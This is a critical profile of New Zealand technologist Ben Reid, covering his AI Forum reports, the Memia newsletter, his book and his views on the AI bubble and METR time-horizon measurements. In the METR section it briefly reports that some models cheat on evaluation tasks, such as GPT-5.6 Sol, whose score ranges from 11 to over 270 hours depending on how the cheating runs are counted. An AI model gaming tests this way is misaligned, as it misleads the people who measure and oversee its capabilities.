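# Ben Reid on AI: the AI Forum of New Zealand, the Memia newsletter and his views on AI's future

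## Ben Reid and the AI Forum of New Zealand, 2017 to 2020

Ben Reid is a New Zealand technologist who advises businesses and public bodies on artificial intelligence (AI) and writes about its future. He was the first executive director of the AI Forum of New Zealand, an association of companies, universities and government bodies that promotes the use of AI in the country. In January 2020, soon after leaving that job, he started a weekly newsletter called Memia.

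He came to the Forum from industry rather than from AI research. BioTechNZ's *AI for Business* (2018), a speaker list for a trade event, credits him with 24 years in software development and technology consulting, for multinational vendors, start-ups and government, and with a term as chairman of Canterbury Tech, a regional industry body. A promotional profile from his speakers' agency, Essential Talent's *Technology Futurist, AI Forum NZ Founder & Fast Forward Aotearoa Author*, adds that he chaired Canterbury Angel Investors. (Aotearoa is the Māori name for New Zealand, and Reid uses it throughout his writing.)

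A few terms recur in his work and the debate around it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

NZTech, a national body for the technology industry, initiated the Forum, according to Scoop's *NZ aspiring to be southern hemisphere's AI capital* (2017). It launched in Wellington in June 2017, chaired by Stu Christie, an investment manager at the New Zealand Venture Investment Fund. Reid was executive director by July, when he signed the first newsletter, *Join The AI Conversation, Connect And Be Involved!* He left in the second half of 2019. A Forum report released on 3 September still lists him under the Forum's name. By the third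 week of November his successor, Emma Naji, was writing the newsletter, and she reported in the Forum's *Seasonal Changes* that he had just arrived in Nepal for a sabbatical. According to the Forum's official notice, *AI Forum announces new Executive Director*, he left for "a new challenge" in the technology sector. eCommerceNews attributed his departure to other business commitments and reported that he and Christie had both signalled months earlier that they would leave.

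The Forum's members fund it. By September 2019 it had 144 members, three times as many as a year earlier, including universities, government departments, start-ups and global technology companies. Its big research projects received additional funding. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, the bank ANZ, Google and Microsoft backed both national reports published under Reid. IBM, NZTech and Auckland's economic development agency also supported the 2018 report, and the insurer IAG and the telecommunications company Spark supported the 2019 one.

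### The 2018 report

The AI Forum of New Zealand's *Shaping a Future New Zealand* (2018) took nearly a year to produce. IDC, a market-research company, interviewed 46 people working with AI and surveyed businesses. Sapere, an economic consultancy, reviewed 58 research papers and built the growth estimates with the independent economist Aaron Schiff. The ministry helped pay for the project and peer-reviewed the economics. NZTech's chief executive, Graeme Muller, was one of two people thanked for "hours of editing".

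The acknowledgements thank Reid only "for collating the final report". The model is therefore Sapere's work and the survey IDC's, and there is no good reason to quote any particular paragraph as Reid's opinion. Reid did sign the letter that launched the report. In it he repeated the headline estimate of economic gain, said that New Zealand business considers AI a game changer, and urged more organisations to "seize the opportunity and invest in AI now".

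The evidence for the game-changer claim is weak. The claim rests on the 52 per cent of survey respondents who said AI would transform, or was already transforming, their own organisation. But IDC distributed the survey through technology-industry and ministry channels and aimed it at firms using or considering AI, and nearly half of the respondents worked in media and telecommunications. According to the report itself, the sample may not represent the economy. A later IDC figure suggests that the sample was far from representative. More than 20 per cent of respondents in 2018 had adopted some form of AI, while the Forum's 2019 report put adoption among New Zealand organisations at 1.2 per cent.

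The headline estimate needs more unpacking. Sapere calculated that AI could make New Zealand's output in 2035 between $22.5 billion and $53.6 billion higher than it would otherwise be, in 2015 New Zealand dollars. It treated AI as a new kind of labour that can stand in for some human labour, following a growth model that the economist Robin Hanson published in 2001. In each of 18 industries, output depends on general technology, human labour, AI "labour" and other capital. The long-run growth rate of an industry then works out as

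$$g_Y=\frac{g_A+p(1-b)\,g_H-p\,b\,g_P}{1-\beta-p\,b}$$

Here *g* stands for the yearly growth rate of output (*Y*), general technology (*A*), human labour (*H*) or the price of the computing that delivers AI (*P*). The weights *p* and *β* show how important labour and other capital, respectively, are in production. The share of job types that AI can do is *b*, which is zero without AI.

In manufacturing, for example, output had grown by about 0.8 per cent a year since 1991, and the formula returns that figure when *b* is zero. If AI could do a tenth of the work, growth would rise to roughly 2.2 per cent. Most of that increase comes from the assumption that computing for AI gets 20 per cent cheaper every year. If it got 10 per cent cheaper each year instead, the increase would roughly halve.

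To estimate *b*, Sapere started from a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which gave each occupation a probability of automation. Sapere treated that probability as the share of the occupation that AI could take over, although a 50 per cent chance that a job disappears does not mean that half the job will disappear. It then scaled the numbers down for each industry's readiness to reorganise, and multiplied them by 0.2 for a low estimate or 0.4 for a high one. The multipliers are Sapere's judgement of realistic uptake, and they account for the whole difference between $22.5 billion and $53.6 billion. Sapere described its numbers as the "size of the prize" rather than a forecast. The report's summary and Reid's letter give only the top of the range, as "up to" $54 billion.

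The model also assumes that everyone whose work AI takes over moves to another, equally productive task in the same industry, so it can't show that automation will leave workers better employed.

The jobs chapter uses a separate argument, based on history. An earlier New Zealand study had applied Frey and Osborne's figures to the local labour market and found that 46 per cent of jobs could be lost within decades. The Forum argued that such changes are slow. Mobile phones, household broadband and business computing each took about 13 years to spread, so AI would need perhaps 15, and firms would need another 10 to 25 to reorganise around it. Over 40 years, ordinary labour market turnover would displace more than ten million jobs, so a worst case of a million lost to AI would be a tenth of the total. The Forum concluded that AI "will not lead to mass unemployment" and that existing support for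 people who lose their jobs should be enough.

New Zealand did absorb very large shifts out of farming and manufacturing, and the 21,000 typists and stenographers it had in 1966 were not all left permanently unemployed. But the figure of a tenth depends on spreading the losses over 40 years. The report's own range for the transition was 20 to 40 years, and at 20 the same arithmetic gives a fifth. The turnover figures also include seasonal and temporary jobs, which often come back, whereas automated occupations generally do not. The report's growth model has AI reaching its full potential by 2035, 20 years after the model's starting point, while its reassurance about jobs relies on a transition that may take 40 years. If adoption is fast enough to deliver the $54 billion by 2035, workers have less time to adjust. The report did say that evidence of substantial harm should prompt a rethink,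 and that policymakers might agree in advance on "trigger points" for action.

The report was less optimistic about law and ethics. It described a system in American courts that gave black defendants higher risk scores, and face-analysis software that worked better on lighter skin. It criticised the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public body that runs New Zealand's no-fault injury insurance, for not explaining how its software predicted recovery times. It also raised the question of who should be responsible for a crash by a driverless car: the owner, the manufacturer, whoever wrote the algorithm or whoever supplied the data. Only 15 per cent of firms planning to use AI intended to set up an ethics committee, though 68 per cent of respondents were concerned about biased, unfair or inaccurate decisions.

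The report mostly did not propose regulation in response to these worries. It warned that rules made too early could have unintended effects and make the country less competitive, and said New Zealand's common law, in which judges adapt principles case by case, could respond to new situations. It described a proposal from University of Otago researchers for an agency to oversee predictive AI in publicly funded bodies, publish a list of the systems in use and check them for bias, but did not include the proposal in its recommendations.

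The 14 recommendations fell under six themes. The main one was a national AI strategy to coordinate research funding, the government's own use of AI, private investment and links with overseas institutions. Canada, France, Singapore and others already had funded plans, but New Zealand had none and would not publish a strategy until 2025. The other themes were public awareness, adoption by business, the release of government data, the supply of skilled people, and law and ethics. The legal recommendations were for New Zealand to take a more prominent role in efforts towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, review how accident compensation would handle crashes by autonomous vehicles, and add exceptions to copyright law so that companies could mine text and data.

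### The 2019 roadmap

Sixteen months later the government had still not produced a strategy, and the Forum changed its tactics. The AI Forum of New Zealand's *Towards Our Intelligent Future* (2019) argued that New Zealand "shouldn't wait" for one. It proposed applying AI straight away to goals the government already had, such as fewer road deaths, less child poverty, adaptation to climate change and faster productivity growth. Its policy framework followed steps recommended by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to Scoop's *AI Forum research provides a policy framework for NZ* (2019).

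The roadmap deliberately made no new recommendations, stating that those of 2018 were "more relevant than ever" but still "in the early stages of being absorbed". Instead, it made five suggestions: consider AI for every priority policy goal; include it in every industry development plan; choose a manageable number of flagship projects, for example in health, transport and the environment; pay for them through partnerships between government, companies, iwi (Māori tribes) and universities; and let those projects create the demand for skills, data and research. Muller put the change of course more bluntly in NZTech's *AI can make a positive impact on NZ's economy, society and well-being*, saying that a national strategy "would be nice", but that technology was moving so fast "we just need to get on with it".

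The roadmap compared New Zealand with more than twenty countries that had national strategies, many with funding committed for five years or more. It argued that well-aimed, "relatively small investments" could bring substantial gains in a small country, and did not recommend matching the other countries' spending.

On skills, it called for AI to be included in the school technology curriculum and for free online courses for the public, like those some other countries had introduced. It treated immigration as a stopgap. It also found that very few women, Māori or Pasifika (people of Pacific Island descent) worked in AI in New Zealand.

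The roadmap addressed trust mainly through data, proposing pilots in agriculture, tourism and health of "data trusts", legal structures that let organisations share data for agreed purposes. It also covered Māori interests much more fully than the 2018 report had. It included a first examination of Māori attitudes to AI and called for Māori to be included in any decision on AI policy and regulation, in keeping with the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown.

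Law and ethics had their own recommendations in 2018, but the new approach left them out of the five suggestions of 2019. The roadmap's framework instead lists "ethical principles and regulation" with skills, research and data, as foundations that AI projects would develop as they went along. The safeguards would therefore come after the projects, or at best alongside them. This may have been realistic, given how slowly the government was moving, but it weakened the case for settling the rules before the systems were in use.

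Both reports discussed AGI only briefly. The earlier one called it theoretical and kept to "narrow" AI, which performs a specific task. The roadmap cited a 2013 survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050. It noted that others had questioned the survey and concluded that, for now, AGI "resides within the realm of science fiction".

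Reid is listed first among the roadmap's contributors, but no passage is attributed to him. Lawyers from two firms contributed to the sections on law, and other people gathered case studies and research. As with the 2018 report, Reid led the organisation that published it, but his own views have to be found in other sources.

### Promoting AI and making it trustworthy

In a late 2017 press release, NZTech quoted Reid as saying that New Zealand needed to embrace AI "at a faster rate". He complained that companies and government had "yet to engage significantly" or to build their own capability, and that boards were still working out what AI meant for their strategy. He also named greater inequality and unemployment in disrupted professions as risks. He was less categorical than the report that followed about six months later, which flatly denied that there would be mass unemployment.

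Reid returned to the subject of jobs in an interview with a student journalist at about the time of the 2018 report. Hempleman reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that he called the fear of job losses valid, though not as "cut and dry" as people often think. He compared AI to the early motor car, which put blacksmiths out of work but created jobs for mechanics and road builders. He thought the modern equivalent of building roads was investment in skills, data handling and new business models, with a key role for government. The analogy supports that investment better than it supports calm about jobs, because it leaves out what happened to the blacksmiths after they lost their work. The 2018 report, which Reid collated, gave more detail about displaced workers. It cited OECD findings that those in New Zealand lose more income than those in other countries, that most don't qualify for the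 unemployment benefit, and that half get no redundancy pay.

All of this came from the head of an association whose members and funders included companies that sell AI and so gain when others buy it. When the Forum was set up, Jackson (2017), in *NZTech sets up AI Forum*, mocked NZTech for "over-egging the pudding" in a press release with an unsupported claim that AI was the world's fastest-growing disruptive technology. He did not accuse the Forum of bending its research.

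Some of the 2018 report's content did suit its funders' interests. It led with the highest figure in its range of economic gains. Business adoption received four recommendations, more than any other theme. The copyright exceptions would have helped AI developers directly, and the proposal for an oversight agency, which might have constrained some of them, appeared only in a box in the text. None of this proves that funders shaped the findings. The Forum published Sapere's method in enough detail for others to critique it, criticised a public agency over its software, and passed on the OECD's advice that New Zealand consider unemployment insurance and longer notice periods. Its members also included universities and government departments with no AI products to sell. The fairest reading is probably that the Forum was open about how the research was done but used the summaries to promote it.

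The Forum responded to doubts about its motives by calling itself a "trusted independent body" and taking on ethics itself. In late 2017 it joined the Partnership on AI, an international body that develops good practice for the technology. Joining did little to guarantee the Forum's independence, because Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the Partnership's founders and also paid for the Forum's 2018 report. That report recommended a working group on AI ethics and society, and proposed formalising the Forum's own groups in the role. By September 2019, according to Christie's introduction to the roadmap, working groups were developing "practical ethical and legal principles".

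The Forum released the result, *Trustworthy AI in Aotearoa*, in March 2020. eCommerceNews' *AI Forum of New Zealand stories* describes it as guidelines on developing and using AI, intended to help build public trust. The roadmap's chapter on ethics suggests the concerns that led to it: fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and safety. *Emma Naji*, a profile on the OECD's AI website, calls the principles "a first step". A membership association can't make law, so the guidelines could bind only organisations that chose to follow them. Companies that ignored them were still subject to any privacy, consumer or human rights law that already applied.

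Little is recorded about Reid's part in the principles. He was executive director while the working groups were preparing them, not an author of the text. Naji was in charge when the Forum published them, about four months after Reid had left, and by then Reid was already writing Memia.

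## The Memia newsletter and the book Fast Forward Aotearoa, 2020 to 2024

Reid sent out the first issue of Memia, with about ten links, on 15 January 2020. In Memia's *Into 2026* (2026), he reported that he was scanning more than 2,000 articles a week, that most issues had over 150 links with summaries, and that more than 3,000 people received them. He keeps up with the field by writing the newsletter and sharing his notes with subscribers, which he calls "learning out loud".

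AI was not always the newsletter's main subject. *Memia 2022.02* (Reid, 2022) led with the volcanic eruption in Tonga, then covered undersea cables, Finland's nuclear waste store, cryptocurrency software and a millionaire's anti-ageing routine. The free part had one short item on machine learning, about a project to map the world's solar panels. The email was so long that Gmail cut it off, and readers who paid NZ$99 a year also got extra essays.

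In a 2020 issue, though, he had written that serious uses for generative AI were "just around the corner", and that software might soon produce the work of architects, lawyers, teachers and writers, among others. He was thinking of generative adversarial networks, a technique that trains two neural networks against each other until one makes convincing fakes. He was right about the uses, but ChatGPT and the popular image generators of 2022 rely on other techniques. He reprinted the passage in his 2023 review for Memia and claimed "some prediction points", which seems fair.

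After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the newsletter expanded. In 2023 Reid published 50 weekly issues, 20 collections of longer reading and 25 posts on New Zealand, and finished with a 19,000-word review of the year. He was already wondering whether AI could help with the work. At one point the weekly issue alone took more than 16 hours, on top of his paid work.

### Sensorium

His solution was Sensorium, software he developed during 2025 by telling AI coding tools what he wanted; they wrote almost all of the code. Sensorium collects stories from news feeds, sorts them into 11 sections and 90 subsections, and summarises them. By the end of 2025 Reid was spending five or six hours a week on the newsletter. A mid-2026 issue of Memia (2026) described the newsletter as "now largely produced using Memia Sensorium", with AI agents reading more than 60 feeds.

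Reid puts the productivity gain at more than tenfold. Measured by hours alone, it is about threefold, and the rest depends on how much one values scanning more articles. Six hours for 150 stories leaves less than two and a half minutes for each, including the time to choose them from 2,000. He says he tries to go back to original sources, especially scientific papers, but he can't be doing that for most items at that speed. He acknowledges the risk that the software will invent facts but gives no error rate.

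He also admits that the newsletter had gone "wide and shallow". The time he once spent on Sunday essays had gone into coding, and he skipped his annual review for 2025. The missing essays are probably a bigger loss than the odd bad summary for anyone trying to learn what Reid thinks, because a list of links shows what interests him but not which views he would defend. He planned to return to essays in 2026 and to write a short "Picks of the week" himself.

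Reid wanted Sensorium to save time, but he also wants to control the filter that decides what he reads, instead of leaving it to social media companies whose aims he distrusts. He similarly warns readers that if they ask a commercial chatbot for a news digest, they have no idea what agenda its "feed editor" has. The same doubt would apply to Sensorium if it relied on a commercial model for its summaries. Reid concedes that only open-source models running on one's own machine would be neutral, and that these are still some way behind the best. He also promised to release Sensorium's code, which would let other people check how it sorts stories, but not how a model behind it was trained.

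### Independence and income

Memia carries no advertising. Reid says he values "not self-censoring" to suit commercial or establishment interests, and relies on paying subscribers to keep it that way. He writes as an outsider to both AI powers, describing himself as a bungee cord stretched between New Zealand at one end and Silicon Valley and China at the other. He says American and Chinese models each have their own country's values built in, and he takes neither side. He regards most technologies as neutral tools, and on most issues he prefers asking rhetorical questions to taking a hard ethical stance. That makes him an open-minded guide, but it can be hard to tell whether he is raising a question or stating his position.

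Most of his income seems to come from consulting and speaking, which he calls his day job. He advises companies on AI strategy, using his own framework, and offers them a tool for planning their AI investments. His speakers' agency, Essential Talent, also advertises board workshops and ongoing advisory work. He is an adviser in Beachheads, a programme run by the government's export agency. BusinessDesk mentioned this role in June 2023 and called him "Aotearoa's leading futurist". *Memia speaking and media appearances roundup Jan-Jun 2023* (Reid, 2023) lists eleven engagements, including a marketing conference and a briefing for company directors.

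Reid says the newsletter feeds into this work and brings in new contacts. He has no advertisers to please, but he does sell advice, which is easier to sell when boards believe that AI is moving fast and they are falling behind. He may well believe this himself, but his more urgent claims are still worth checking against the views of people who don't sell advice on AI.

### Commentary on New Zealand policy in 2023

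Alongside the weekly issue, Reid ran a second series, Fast Forward Aotearoa, about technology and New Zealand's future. It began before 2023. The issues mixed comment on the week's news with draft instalments of a book, which only paying subscribers could read.

Reid (2023), in *Fast Forward Aotearoa #27*, discussed Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori have collective rights over data about them. He quoted the researcher Karaitiana Taiuru, who argues that families and tribes own data together, as they do land, and that the Treaty of Waitangi guarantees them a say in how others collect, store and reuse it. Reid said he lacked deep knowledge of the field, but found it "extremely difficult" to see how such control could work against large generative models. As he saw it, developers either include a text in their training data or leave it out, and a text they leave out will be lost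 to history, much as nobody finds a website that has opted out of Google. He expected copyright to be no more effective, and called the lawsuits against AI companies its "final death throes".

This argument is too hasty. Taiuru's definition also covers things such as who may see a person's records and where an agency keeps them, which have little to do with training a chatbot. Owners can also license their material, so they don't have to choose between giving it away and being forgotten. News publishers were doing this by 2024, and BusinessDesk covered those deals in the same podcast episode in which Reid talked about his book. Reid also has an interest in the matter because Memia summarises other people's journalism, work he acknowledged in 2026 falls in a "commercial grey area".

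He was more convincing on the question of who would control the models. He asked whether New Zealanders wanted Microsoft, Google and a few other American and Chinese companies to "gatekeep access to all global cultural knowledge", or whether national and international law should require open models instead. He didn't answer the question. But an open-model law would be hard to reconcile with what Taiuru was asking for, because once anyone can download a model trained on Māori material, no tribe can withdraw it.

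In May Reid turned his attention to the general election due that October. The NZ Herald had found that the National Party, then in opposition, was using AI-generated pictures in attack advertisements, including images of two nurses and a crime victim. Its leader, Christopher Luxon, had not known about this. Reid led his 29 May issue with generative AI in politics, and two days later the public broadcaster, Radio New Zealand (RNZ), ran an interview with him. In RNZ's *This election year, we need to brace ourselves for AI* (2023), he said that National's pictures were not much to worry about in themselves. He was more concerned that politics might become nothing but attack ads, and that people acting in bad faith would spread fakes through channels such as Telegram, where the rules on political advertising have little effect.

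The same week, at a public discussion, he described the danger as a "denial of service attack on the truth". In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a website with junk requests until real visitors can't get through. On this view, fakes don't need to fool anyone if there are so many of them that voters give up looking for what is true. The analogy is good, but it doesn't fit well with his advice that people should educate themselves about AI and not wait for governments to tighten the rules. Visitors to a flooded website can't fix it by being better informed, because somebody has to block the junk requests. Reid did accept that the use of AI in campaigning could get out of control without proper policing.

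By December he was harsher about National, which had won the election. His review of the year counted politicians among the "peddlers" of misinformation and cited a National advertisement showing an AI-generated ram raid, a burglary in which thieves drive a car into a shop. This example fell short of the flood of misinformation he had warned about.

Over the winter he covered proposals for an online regulator, a "national conversation" on generative AI and the effect of AI on universities. On 31 July he covered the government's guidelines on generative AI. ChatGPT had by then been public for eight months, and delays like that are central to his book's argument. The 31 July issue was the last in the series before he stopped to finish the book.

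### The book

The book took much longer than Reid had expected, partly because he had to completely rewrite the chapter on AI to bring it up to date. In *Fast Forward Aotearoa Digital Book Release*, Reid (2024) invited subscribers to a launch in Christchurch on 5 March 2024. He published the paperback that May through his own company. It covers 20 "exponential technologies" and has 600 pages, 840 footnotes and 42 illustrations that his collaborator Sam Ragnarsson made with AI.

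Reid's argument starts with New Zealand's political, legal and economic institutions, which it inherited from a slower age. Dangerfield, a freelance journalist, reports Reid's view that the export economy still follows a template set by the first shipment of frozen meat more than a century ago. The country sells meat, wood, fruit and wine, and buys fuel, manufactured goods and technology. Most of the technology comes from five American companies. Reid thinks two things will soon strain this arrangement. Technology is improving exponentially, faster than the institutions can adapt, and climate change, the loss of species, demographic change and geopolitical tension are arriving together in what he and others call a "polycrisis". New Zealand is especially exposed to geopolitical tension because it depends on China as a customer and on the United States for security.

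Reid says New Zealand's leaders have left the country on "strategic cruise control", assuming that what worked before will keep working. He asks whether a country that relies on a handful of foreign companies for its technology still has economic sovereignty. He also asks whether, in 20 years, New Zealand wants to make the product, the machine that makes the product, or the system that builds the machine.

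In *Fast Forward Aotearoa*, Reid (2024) proposes a national technology strategy of "10 missions and 100 technology solutions". It would put money into building technology within New Zealand, into foresight, and into partnerships with like-minded countries and organisations. He gives details in NZBusiness' *Here comes the future, ready or not*, where he calls for automating large parts of government service delivery. He suggests working out what public services would look like, and cost, if someone redesigned them from scratch around software and AI. He wants New Zealand to find a valuable technology product that the world will need in 10 to 15 years, to take over from farming and tourism. He also wants the country to discuss how an independent foreign policy would work if American dominance ends, and to aim to remove more greenhouse gas than it emits, with AI helping to measure pollution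 and track wildlife.

Some of these views differ clearly from those he expressed at the AI Forum. In 2018 he had promoted AI for the growth it could bring. Now he asked why the country was "hypnotised" by GDP, and doubted that growth was worth having unless it could be separated from emissions. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been freer to voice such doubts once he no longer spoke for an industry association.

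He also told NZBusiness that New Zealand had missed the chance to invest in AI five years earlier because it "just didn't see it coming". But the Forum, under Reid, was telling the country to act at the time. If the problem is that governments are slow to take such advice, another strategy document is an odd way to fix it, particularly one with a hundred solutions. The Forum's 2019 roadmap had asked for a manageable number of flagship projects.

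Reid argues that the government should automate because every business is doing so, but a benefits office, unlike a business, can't accept losing the people its software serves badly. Buying the AI from the usual American suppliers would also deepen the dependence that Reid wants to escape, so the proposal only makes sense if the investment in local technology comes first or the government uses open models.

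That investment faces the obstacle of a small home market, which is a problem for most things a country might want to build for itself. Reid had already encountered it in his newsletter in February 2023, when he discussed a report by the bank Westpac on why New Zealand's builders don't build houses in factories. Westpac concluded that the business case "doesn't add up" because the factories are expensive, the population is small and builders already make good money. Reid called this an "overcautious banker's-eye view". He thought that a few newcomers could set up modular factories, tied into international supply chains, in time for the next boom, and that others might find niches. That is possible, but he gave no costs to counter Westpac's reasoning and instead offered to write a research paper on commission.

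There is a deeper tension between the book's optimism about technology and Reid's views on the environment. In his review of 2023 he discussed a paper by the ecologist William Rees, who argues that humanity is using up the planet faster than it can recover, that a major fall in population is inevitable this century, and that mainstream climate "solutions" will make things worse. Reid wrote that it was "hard to fault his logic". If Rees is right, many technological solutions would add to the problem. Reid hopes AI will find a way out, perhaps by inventing a chemical process that strips carbon dioxide from the air. He told NZBusiness that he would like to think this likely, but added that "hope is not a strategy". He described his position in 2023 as a "quantum superposition" of optimism and doom. That is honest, but it doesn't help a government decide which of the hundred solutions to fund.

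The book had a friendly reception. Peter Griffin of BusinessDesk, who interviewed Reid on his podcast in 2023 and 2024, called it "a techno-optimist's manifesto" and wrote that Reid "may be 50 years ahead of most of us" but made a compelling case for catching up. The book's publicity uses the quotation. NZBusiness and Dangerfield set out Reid's ideas at length without putting any objections to him.

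Readers of the series were sometimes more critical. After a guest writer compared railways with special corridors for self-driving vehicles, a mechanical engineer wrote in to say that such a road could never approach rail's capacity or efficiency, and that the country should move its truck freight onto trains instead. The engineer acknowledged that New Zealand uses its railways so little that the point might be moot. Reid printed the letter without disputing it.

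## The pace of AI, the investment bubble and jobs, 2025 to 2026

By late 2025 Reid, who had spent years promoting AI, thought investors had become too enthusiastic about it. In *Futurist Ben Reid on the AI bubble, open source, and NZ's future*, an undated interview for the AI Corner podcast, he predicted an imminent correction in AI investment and called AI agents overhyped. He made a similar prediction to The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, in December 2025, but it is unclear which came first.

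### The bubble

In *The impact on NZ if the AI bubble bursts*, Greive (2025) reports that Reid sees AI as a transformative technology but thinks investment has probably got ahead of adoption. Reid called the bubble clear and very large, and said "it's hard to believe it's not going to pop any day now".

Many in the industry were saying much the same. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in August that investors were overexcited, and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank had just sold its entire US$5 billion stake in the chipmaker Nvidia. Greive also worried about circular deals. Anthropic, for example, agreed to spend US$30 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, which runs on Nvidia chips, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to US$5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to US$10 billion. The sellers were helping to fund their own customer, so trouble at one company could quickly spread to the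 others.

A bubble can form even around an important technology. Investors may be right that everyone will use AI and still lose money, because they paid too much, backed the wrong company or borrowed to build data centres years before there were enough customers. Reid compared the situation to the dotcom bust, in which dozens of overhyped companies failed while Google and Amazon survived and the internet kept growing. In the same article, the economist Shamubeel Eaqub made the comparison at more length and added the nineteenth-century railway booms, which ruined many investors but left the tracks behind.

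Reid hoped that an AI bust would leave behind cheap computing. He asked readers to imagine "intelligence" becoming abundant and cheap within a year, as data centre operators looked for ways to use their idle chips. He also thought a bust would help New Zealand's technology companies, which struggle to compete for money and staff with start-ups that spend venture capital rapidly to grow.

The comparison is weakest on how long the equipment lasts. Railway tracks can carry trains for decades, but Greive notes that heavily used AI chips can wear out in as little as a couple of years. A glut of computing would therefore be brief unless somebody kept buying chips, though the buildings, power connections and trained models would last longer. Reid said "timing is everything", and a New Zealand company would need to have a product ready when prices fell.

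Reid was probably too relaxed about the damage. He pointed out that New Zealand had been close to recession for two years and that technology was a small part of its economy, so he doubted there was "much further to contract". But Tavares (2026), in *AI and New Zealand's Productivity Challenge*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), says New Zealanders hold a large share of their savings abroad, partly through KiwiSaver retirement funds that invest heavily in global shares. Tavares mentions this as a way for them to benefit when technology companies rise in value, but it would also expose them to a crash. A crash might also make investors warier of start-ups everywhere, including the New Zealand ones Reid expected to gain.

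A year later the bubble had not popped. The markets had some bad weeks, including one in February 2026. Greive had named Anthropic among the companies that might collapse, but by November it had gone public. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls the offering a blockbuster.

So Reid was wrong that a crash would come "any day now". His underlying claim, that investment had outrun adoption, is harder to judge. A successful share sale shows that investors were still keen, which was his complaint, but it is little evidence of whether the AI companies will earn back what they spend. He gave no later date and didn't say how large a fall would count, so a crash in 2028 would be weak evidence that he had been right in 2025.

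### Coding models and METR's time horizons

Reid was more impressed by the technology itself. Early in 2026 he wrote in Memia that AI capabilities had "just stepped up another noticeable notch" with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex. He urged readers to start building their own software with such tools and expected the skill to be in demand that year.

The best-known measure of this kind of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. For some of the longest tasks, it has to estimate the time. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success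 from the time a person would need. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though it will usually finish much sooner.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated time horizons of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5, 3.6 hours for GPT-5 (released in August 2025) and one hour for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The margins of error were wide, but the upward trend fits what Reid had noticed.

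If anything, Reid understated the pace of AI. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting on 14 January that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a time horizon of about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. By early March Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought the forecast was much too cautious. Cotra could tell so soon because the forecast included a number and a date, which Reid's remarks on the pace of AI generally lack.

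Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which an agent should succeed four times out of five. It is a better guide to how much work someone could hand over without checking it.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (margin of error) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
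| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Reid brought up METR's research himself in late February, in *Live with Bernard Hickey and Ben Reid on Citrini's AI report*, a video discussion with a fellow newsletter writer. He said that the horizon was doubling every 0.7 months, then corrected this to 7 months in the notes. The difference is enormous over a year:

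$$2^{12/7}\approx 3.3 \qquad\qquad 2^{12/0.7}\approx 145{,}000$$

At the correct rate, a five-hour horizon grows to about 16 hours in a year. The rate he gave by mistake would increase it to more than 700,000 hours, or roughly 350 years of full-time work.

Reid's correction matches METR's original finding, but METR had already estimated faster growth in newer work. Its January update kept the doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but put it at 131 days for models released since 2023 (roughly sevenfold growth a year) and 89 days for those released since 2024 (about 17-fold). METR gave no margin of error for the 89-day figure. The data file that Metavert read in October had a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, almost the same as in January.

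The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

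The best models have also become too capable for the test. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. Some models cheat as well. METR calculated three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but endorsed none of them. The result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were left out and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

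METR responded by writing harder tasks, and in November it published the results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

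### Were agents overhyped?

These results give some support to what Reid said about agents in the AI Corner interview, and evidence from inside the AI companies gives more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. For the best models at the start of September, the projected 80 per cent horizon was 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate for its real work was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and Google's was about 9 minutes.

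That comparison is not quite fair, because the 26.7 hours is for the best model from any company and is converted from a general index of AI ability. When Naam matched each company's figure to the same model, the gap shrank to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Some tasks that staff give to agents may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, differences in method are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

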